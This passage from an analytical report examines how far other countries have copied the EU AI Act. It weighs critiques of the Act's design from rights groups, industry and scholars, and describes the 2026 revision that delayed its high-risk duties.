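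The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover for breaching most of the Act's duties, and up to 7% of turnover for the banned practices. The €15 million is about 700 times the Korean maximum. South Korea has adopted the Act's vocabulary and a simple version of its high-risk tier, but a company that met only the Korean requirements would be far from complying with the EU's.

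Bologa sees the most imitation in Peru, where she counts two AI laws that echo the EU's approach, and seventeen bills. Peru's main AI law, Law 31814, dates from July 2023, before the EU had settled its own text, and mostly promotes the use of AI. The government added risk tiers in September 2025, in an implementing decree that lists prohibited and high-risk uses. Peru has now enacted something close to the EU's structure, which neither Brazil nor Canada has done. But Bologa reports that analysts doubt whether Peru has the means to supervise companies, so the resemblance may not extend to enforcement.

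### Counting the imitators

Bologa found that, apart from Peru, only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. She does not explain what made a framework "similar" or how she chose the countries, so her count is an informed observer's overview rather than a measurement. It is also slightly too high, because Canada's bill had already died when she wrote.

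Norway is incorporating the whole AI Act into its domestic law, which makes it the closest match anywhere. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), whose treaty requires members to adopt the rules of the EU's single market in return for access to it. Norway would therefore have had to adopt the Act whatever its quality. Switzerland, which stayed out of the EEA, instead plans targeted changes to existing laws to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention.

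Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used a more systematic method in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They studied places that host no frontier AI developer but have some influence over how people use AI, including Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and draft legislation for provisions on general-purpose AI. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing.

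Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Three-quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found do not even define "general-purpose AI", a regulatory category they trace to the AI Act. Most definitions are in guidance and strategies.

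These figures, if anything, overstate the EU's influence. The sample includes the EU itself, France and Germany, where the AI Act is binding, so only seventeen of the twenty could have copied it voluntarily. The researchers also recorded what the provisions require and did not try to establish where governments got the ideas. On the other hand, a study of general-purpose AI can miss imitation of the Act's older core, the rules for high-risk systems, which Colorado and Brazil borrowed. Schwab and colleagues also note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Anyone looking for future imitators only among rich countries could easily miss them.

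### Why so few governments have copied it

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, blames the Act itself. It combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which he calls a "patchwork effect", according to Bologa. Crum reports that Pagallo also finds the text ambiguous in many places and expects the technology to overtake it. Crum also thinks other countries are unlikely to reproduce in full the Act's split supervision, in which national authorities oversee most high-risk systems and the Commission oversees general-purpose models. Still, complexity explains partial copying better than it explains no copying, because a legislature that finds 113 articles too many can adopt just a few of them, as Colorado more or less did.

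Almada gives more weight to the world outside the EU. China has mostly taken its own approach, as its early rules on algorithms and chatbots show, and Donald Trump's administration has pushed back against European regulation that it considers unfair. Countries that want to develop their own approach or follow another ally therefore have alternatives to the EU. Others may admire the Act but lack the experts to apply it. Almada notes that companies may also lobby against EU-style rules at home if they find them too burdensome or can sell a different product in Europe.

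On the day the European Parliament approved the Act, Chatham House's *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) warned that China was also spreading standards through its exports, such as autonomous vehicles and digital tutors. A country that buys these products may adopt Chinese technical standards without debating a law.

The cost of complying before launch may also deter governments from copying the Act. Bologa argues that it makes start-ups pay auditors and produce extensive documentation before they can release anything, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release a product and monitor it afterwards. She overstates the role of auditors, since providers of high-risk systems essentially certify their own risk management, as Crum explains. But documentation and testing cost money even without auditors, and a government that hopes to build an AI industry has an obvious reason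 to let companies postpone those expenses.

The GDPR also gave other countries an incentive that the AI Act lacks. Crum notes that many of them wanted to match the EU's data protection standards so that personal data could flow freely to and from Europe. If a country copies the AI Act, its companies must still meet the EU's requirements when they sell in Europe, and they face similar costs at home.

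The Commission says that other governments need time. In May 2025, Bertuzzi asked Kilian Gross, a Commission official, whether the Act could become an international benchmark like the GDPR, and Gross called it a "pretty compelling" example (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act still a compelling role model for regulation*). Gross accepted that countries have different priorities and tolerate different amounts of risk, but he thought the Act gave them an attractive way to identify and address risks. He also said that the EU had remained consistent amid political volatility.

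That last argument weakened six months later, when the Commission proposed to delay parts of the Act. The EU's institutions agreed to do so in May 2026. The plea for time is more reasonable, since other governments can hardly judge rules that have yet to apply. But California and Brazil both passed privacy laws inspired by the GDPR in 2018, the year it began to apply. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, no government of similar importance has copied it. The comparison is demanding, though, because privacy law, unlike AI law, had decades of precedent behind it.

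### Watching and borrowing

Crum thinks "experimentalist governance" describes the Act's influence better than the Brussels effect does. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this theory to explain what happens when several governments face the same problem and none knows which measures work. In their account, each government chooses its own priorities and methods, watches the others' results, and copies particular practices that seem to suit its circumstances. Over time they may converge on what has worked, or remain different because their situations differ.

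Crum sees the two theories as points on a spectrum that differ in the direction of influence. In the Brussels effect, rules spread outwards from the EU, while in experimentalist governance the EU learns from others as much as they learn from it. Crum argues that the Act suits experimentalist governance because most of it prescribes procedures, such as keeping a risk-management system, and leaves the exact standards for later. He thought other countries might well copy the outright bans, which are among the Act's few concrete rules. Brazil's bill and Peru's decree contain bans, but the laws of Colorado and South Korea do not.

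South Korea fits experimentalist governance best. Its legislators took the idea of a regulated high-impact category, rejected the bans and pre-launch checks, and added subsidies that suited their own industrial policy. Colorado fits fairly well because its lawmakers borrowed selectively, then reconsidered at about the same time as the EU. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, links both Colorado's revision and the EU's agreement to delay its Act to worries about overregulation. The EU's agreement cannot have caused the revision, since both came in May 2026 and Colorado's bill followed an earlier committee's recommendations. But Colorado's lawmakers could have known since the previous November that the Commission had proposed a delay.

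Neither case shows much learning from results, which experimentalist governance depends on. Colorado adopted its law before the EU's was final and repealed it before it had applied to anyone. Its lawmakers had only forecasts, lobbying and the text of other laws to go on. The theory is also easy to confirm, because almost any pattern of partial borrowing is consistent with it. The theory would be more convincing if a government could point to a European rule that had worked in practice and say it was adopting the rule for that reason.

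Brazil and Peru are closer to the Brussels effect, at least in its de jure form, since both started from the EU's tiers and bans. Brazil would be the more important example because it is larger and its bill goes beyond the EU's Act in places. But it has no law yet, and the copyright payments and the ban on autonomous weapons are Brazilian choices that selective borrowing explains more easily. Canada's bill is weak evidence for either theory, because it never reached the stage where the government would have had to decide how much of the European model to keep.

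## Was the law a good model to copy?

Calling the AI Act a "gold standard" implies that it is good as well as widely copied, and neither guarantees the other. Some legal scholars and rights groups think the Act protects people too weakly, while industry groups think it burdens companies too heavily. Some of the industry groups add that poorer countries would suffer most from rules they had no part in writing.

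### Product safety and fundamental rights

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, make the most developed argument against copying the Act. They expected the Act to spread, at least for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and thought this could weaken the protection of fundamental rights around the world.

Their argument starts from the limits of the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and they have not given it a general power to legislate to protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore based most of the Act on the EU's power to harmonise rules across the single market, and modelled the Act on product-safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must check that it meets technical requirements, usually without an outside assessor.

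Product-safety law measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works for a lift whose cable might snap, but Almada and Radu argue that it suits rights badly, because some violations are impossible to quantify and others build up from many acts that each do little damage. Suppose a recruitment program slightly marks down applicants from one neighbourhood. No single rejection looks severe, but if hundreds of employers use the program, those applicants may struggle to find any work.

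The Act also states its requirements in abstract terms. Almada and Radu point out that turning them into software falls to the providers, or to private standards bodies that deliberate in technical language and seldom admit the public. A company may end up deciding what non-discrimination means in its own product.

If these premises hold, anyone who copies the Act also copies its gaps. Companies abroad may take compliance as proof that a system respects rights, and neglect anything the technical requirements don't cover. Governments that lack expertise may adopt the EU's text because writing their own is harder, though Almada and Radu thought this less likely.

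Almada and Radu also criticised the EU's diplomacy. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was then negotiating its own AI convention. The December 2023 draft set out principles such as equality and human dignity for all AI systems within its scope, whereas the Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. The EU's governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022, and in their draft instructions they told it to seek a text fully compatible with the Act. Almada and Radu did not call this a Brussels effect, because the EU was bargaining with other states rather than relying on its market. But they feared it would weaken the convention, which they saw as the one instrument that might have made up for the Act's shortcomings.

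Almada and Radu answer much of their own criticism. They call the Act "a reasoned response" to the EU's goals and constraints, and they credit product-safety law with decades of expertise. Most other countries do not face the EU's limits on what it can legislate, so they can add stronger rights, as Brazil's bill does. Countries also adapt the European rules they import, and Almada and Radu cite the Brazilian scholars Laura Schertel Mendes and Bruno Bioni, among others, on this point.

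The argument is more convincing about the Act's design than about its effects abroad. Few governments have copied the Act, so it has had little chance to do this kind of damage. Copying it also does harm only if a country would otherwise have adopted something stronger, and a country with no AI law might gain from even a flawed copy. The convention is a harder case for the Act's defenders because a broader alternative was already under consideration there.

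### What rights groups said of the deal

Digital-rights groups had reached a similar verdict by looking at particular rules. The day after the deal of 8 December 2023, European Digital Rights (EDRi) published *Deal reached, but too soon to celebrate*, in which its adviser Sarah Chander called the result "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". The deal let police use live facial recognition in public to look for certain suspects and victims and to prevent terrorist attacks. It banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not in policing or at borders, where EDRi thought it most harmful. It also gave developers wide discretion to decide that their own systems were not high-risk. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* described a "two-tiered approach to fundamental rights" that gave migrants less protection than others.

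The groups' complaint about exports is the most relevant to the claim that the Act sets a global standard. The Act bans European companies from selling social-scoring systems in the EU but not from selling them abroad. Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty International's adviser on AI regulation, said of Europe's ambition to be a standard-setter on human rights, "I don't think it's sending the right message" (Context's *What does the EU's AI act mean for human rights?*).

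Context reported that Tudorache told journalists the deal contained "all the safeguards, provisions and the redress that we need". Another defender, quoted in the round-up *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act*, said negotiators had succeeded in "preventing biometric mass surveillance" and blamed national governments for the lack of a full ban on real-time identification. This explanation accounts for the compromise but doesn't answer the objection about exports.

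Tudorache's claim looks too strong given the final text. A coalition of rights groups that included EDRi and Access Now analysed the text in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The groups had won a requirement that some users of high-risk systems assess the impact on fundamental rights, but they found no explicit obligation to prevent the harms these users identified. They had also persuaded lawmakers to make public authorities register their use of high-risk systems in a public database, but police and migration authorities would register theirs in a section closed to the public.

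The coalition also complained that the Act's national security exemption had set a precedent, since the Council of Europe's convention now contained a broad one too. This is consistent with Almada and Radu's fear, but it does not prove that the EU was responsible, because the United States, Israel and other observers also took part in the negotiations and may have wanted the exemption.

The coalition urged lawmakers considering similar laws elsewhere to "learn from the EU's many mistakes", but none of these criticisms was an argument against regulating AI. A government could follow that advice by copying the Act's list of high-risk uses and leaving out the exemptions for police and borders.

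### Did the Act help European AI companies?

Breton had promised start-ups a "launchpad", but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group, predicted slower innovation and an "exodus" of European AI companies. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said that lawmakers should have paused until they understood what they were regulating. Meyer (2023) reported both reactions in Fortune, in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*.

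Both organisations have ties to large American technology companies. CCIA's members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. ITIF's donor list, *Our supporters*, includes those companies or their parents, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and SpaceX. Several of these donors compete with the European start-ups whose welfare the two groups cited. That interest is a reason to ask what European entrepreneurs thought, though it does not make the prediction wrong. Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents these entrepreneurs, said that the provisions for smaller companies would "fortify and empower" Europe's start-ups.

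The deal did not obviously deter investors. Meyer reported in the same newsletter that the French developer Mistral had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by two American venture capital firms. But Mistral is only one company, and it raised the money before the rules applied, so its success is poor evidence that the law would be a launchpad.

Later evidence against the Act is weak too. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as finding that the EU had created no company worth more than €1 billion in fifty years. Draghi's threshold was €100 billion, and Mistral alone is worth more than €1 billion. ITIF also cites his finding that nearly 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth at least $1 billion, had moved abroad, but that figure covers departures only up to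 2021, three years before the Act became law. Most of ITIF's other evidence concerns the GDPR.

FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, an opinion piece from the organisation behind a Saudi investment forum, cites a survey in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported launch delays. It is hard to tell from this combined figure how much the Act contributed, because the Act does not bind British companies that sell only in the UK. GovAI's study of model releases could separate the two markets, and it found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any releases.

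The Act has done worse at giving start-ups legal certainty, which was how Breton said regulation would help them. The Commission published its guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties a few days before they were due to begin, and conceded that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". It also gave national authorities an extra year to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test new systems under supervision. These were the part of the Act that most resembled a launchpad for start-ups. The predictions that the Act would help start-ups or drive companies away have not yet been fully tested, because the most expensive duties have not begun.

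### Poorer countries

In a 2026 report, ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules to poorer countries "regulatory imperialism". It argues that these countries have no say in EU legislation but depend on European trade and investment, so they feel they must adopt rules that their regulators cannot enforce and their companies cannot afford. ITIF says these countries then lose the benefits of new technology, while established Western firms, which already comply, gain an advantage.

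ITIF's best evidence is about the capacity to enforce data protection law. Kenya's regulator reported a 76% gap between the resources it had and those it needed. Cape Verde's regulator issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines. In Brazil, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from none to 17 by 2021, compared with four domestic firms. AI regulation needs scarcer skills than data protection, so the concern about capacity applies there too. Almada and Radu share this concern and cite the legal scholar Cecil Abungu's work on algorithmic discrimination in developing countries.

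Other parts of the case are weaker. ITIF blames restrictions on data for a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR began to apply only in May 2018. The charge of coercion also fits the GDPR better than the AI Act. ITIF complains that the EU held up Kenya's data protection law as a model but did not reward Kenya by letting personal data flow freely there. The AI Act includes no such reward. A Kenyan company selling hiring software to a German employer must follow rules that Kenyans had no vote on, but exporters to any regulated market are in the same position.

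Not all officials in these countries feel that the EU is imposing its rules on them. ITIF itself quotes Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, who called the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets "among the best frameworks". Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the more demanding duties for AI providers. ITIF would presumably answer that dependence on Europe shapes such preferences. But it is awkward for ITIF to defend these countries' autonomy by telling them which laws to reject, and its donors would have to comply with whatever laws they passed. The report's advice that governments should fit AI rules to local needs and cooperate with their neighbours does not depend on the charge of imperialism.

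### What the EU changed

The EU began to revise the Act before most of it applied. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which tied the start of the high-risk duties to the technical standards that companies would use to comply. Those standards were running late. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, the duties would start six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. If the Commission never confirmed this, they would start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

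Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Articles about the Act that still give August 2026 as the start of those duties are out of date.

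| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
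| Ban on AI for making sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The negotiators dropped the link to standards and turned the Commission's latest possible start dates into fixed ones. Companies gained certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready.

The regulation also changed some of the Act's substance. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take measures to help them learn. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission may also limit particular duties where other product laws protect people equally well. But the regulation made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into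 the largest online platforms. The Office can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose fines.

### Retreat or correction?

GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, part of a series produced in partnership with Microsoft, quotes Kai Zenner, who advises the MEP Axel Voss on digital policy, as saying in Geneva in 2025, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law." The remark helps the Act's critics, but Zenner has also defended the law. In August 2024 he told the law firm Simmons & Simmons, for *Kai Zenner's inside view* (2024), that it was "no regulatory monster" and rested on substantial preparation. Zenner and Hallensleben's *Don't abandon our values* also argued against a pause.

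Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, said ChatGPT's arrival put lawmakers under "enormous time pressure" when they added the rules for general-purpose models. Breton had treated speed as an advantage, but it also led the EU to promise a starting date for high-risk duties before anyone had written the standards.

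Those who see the revision as a retreat can point to the pressure behind it. Zenner and Hallensleben listed an industry backlash and direct requests from the US government among the reasons the Commission was reportedly considering a pause. The consultant Mark Foster had already warned that the "debacle" over implementation could damage the EU's reputation as a standard-setter (Foster 2025, in *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back*). The Council of the EU, in its statement on the final vote, presented the revision as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

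The delay will also have lasting effects. Under the Act, most high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the new duties until their makers significantly change the design. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting those duties. The extra sixteen months allow more products to qualify for the exemption, although frequent updates may end it for many of them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

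The revision can be defended as an ordinary correction, first because the standards were missing. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the abstract requirements meant, and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would judge compliance. The revision kept most of the high-risk duties and added a ban, which Agence Europe links to the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, said it gave the EU "the tools to act" when providers do not address systems that compromise fundamental rights (European Parliament, on the deal of May 2026). Zenner also insisted in Geneva that lawmakers had designed the Act to evolve.

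Calling the changes a correction makes sense for the new dates, because the standards were late. It makes less sense for the softer duty on staff training, which had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on standards. The EU justified softening that duty by citing the burden on smaller companies, which is closer to what industry had been saying since 2023. If the standards are finished by 2027, a second postponement that year would be much harder to defend as a correction.
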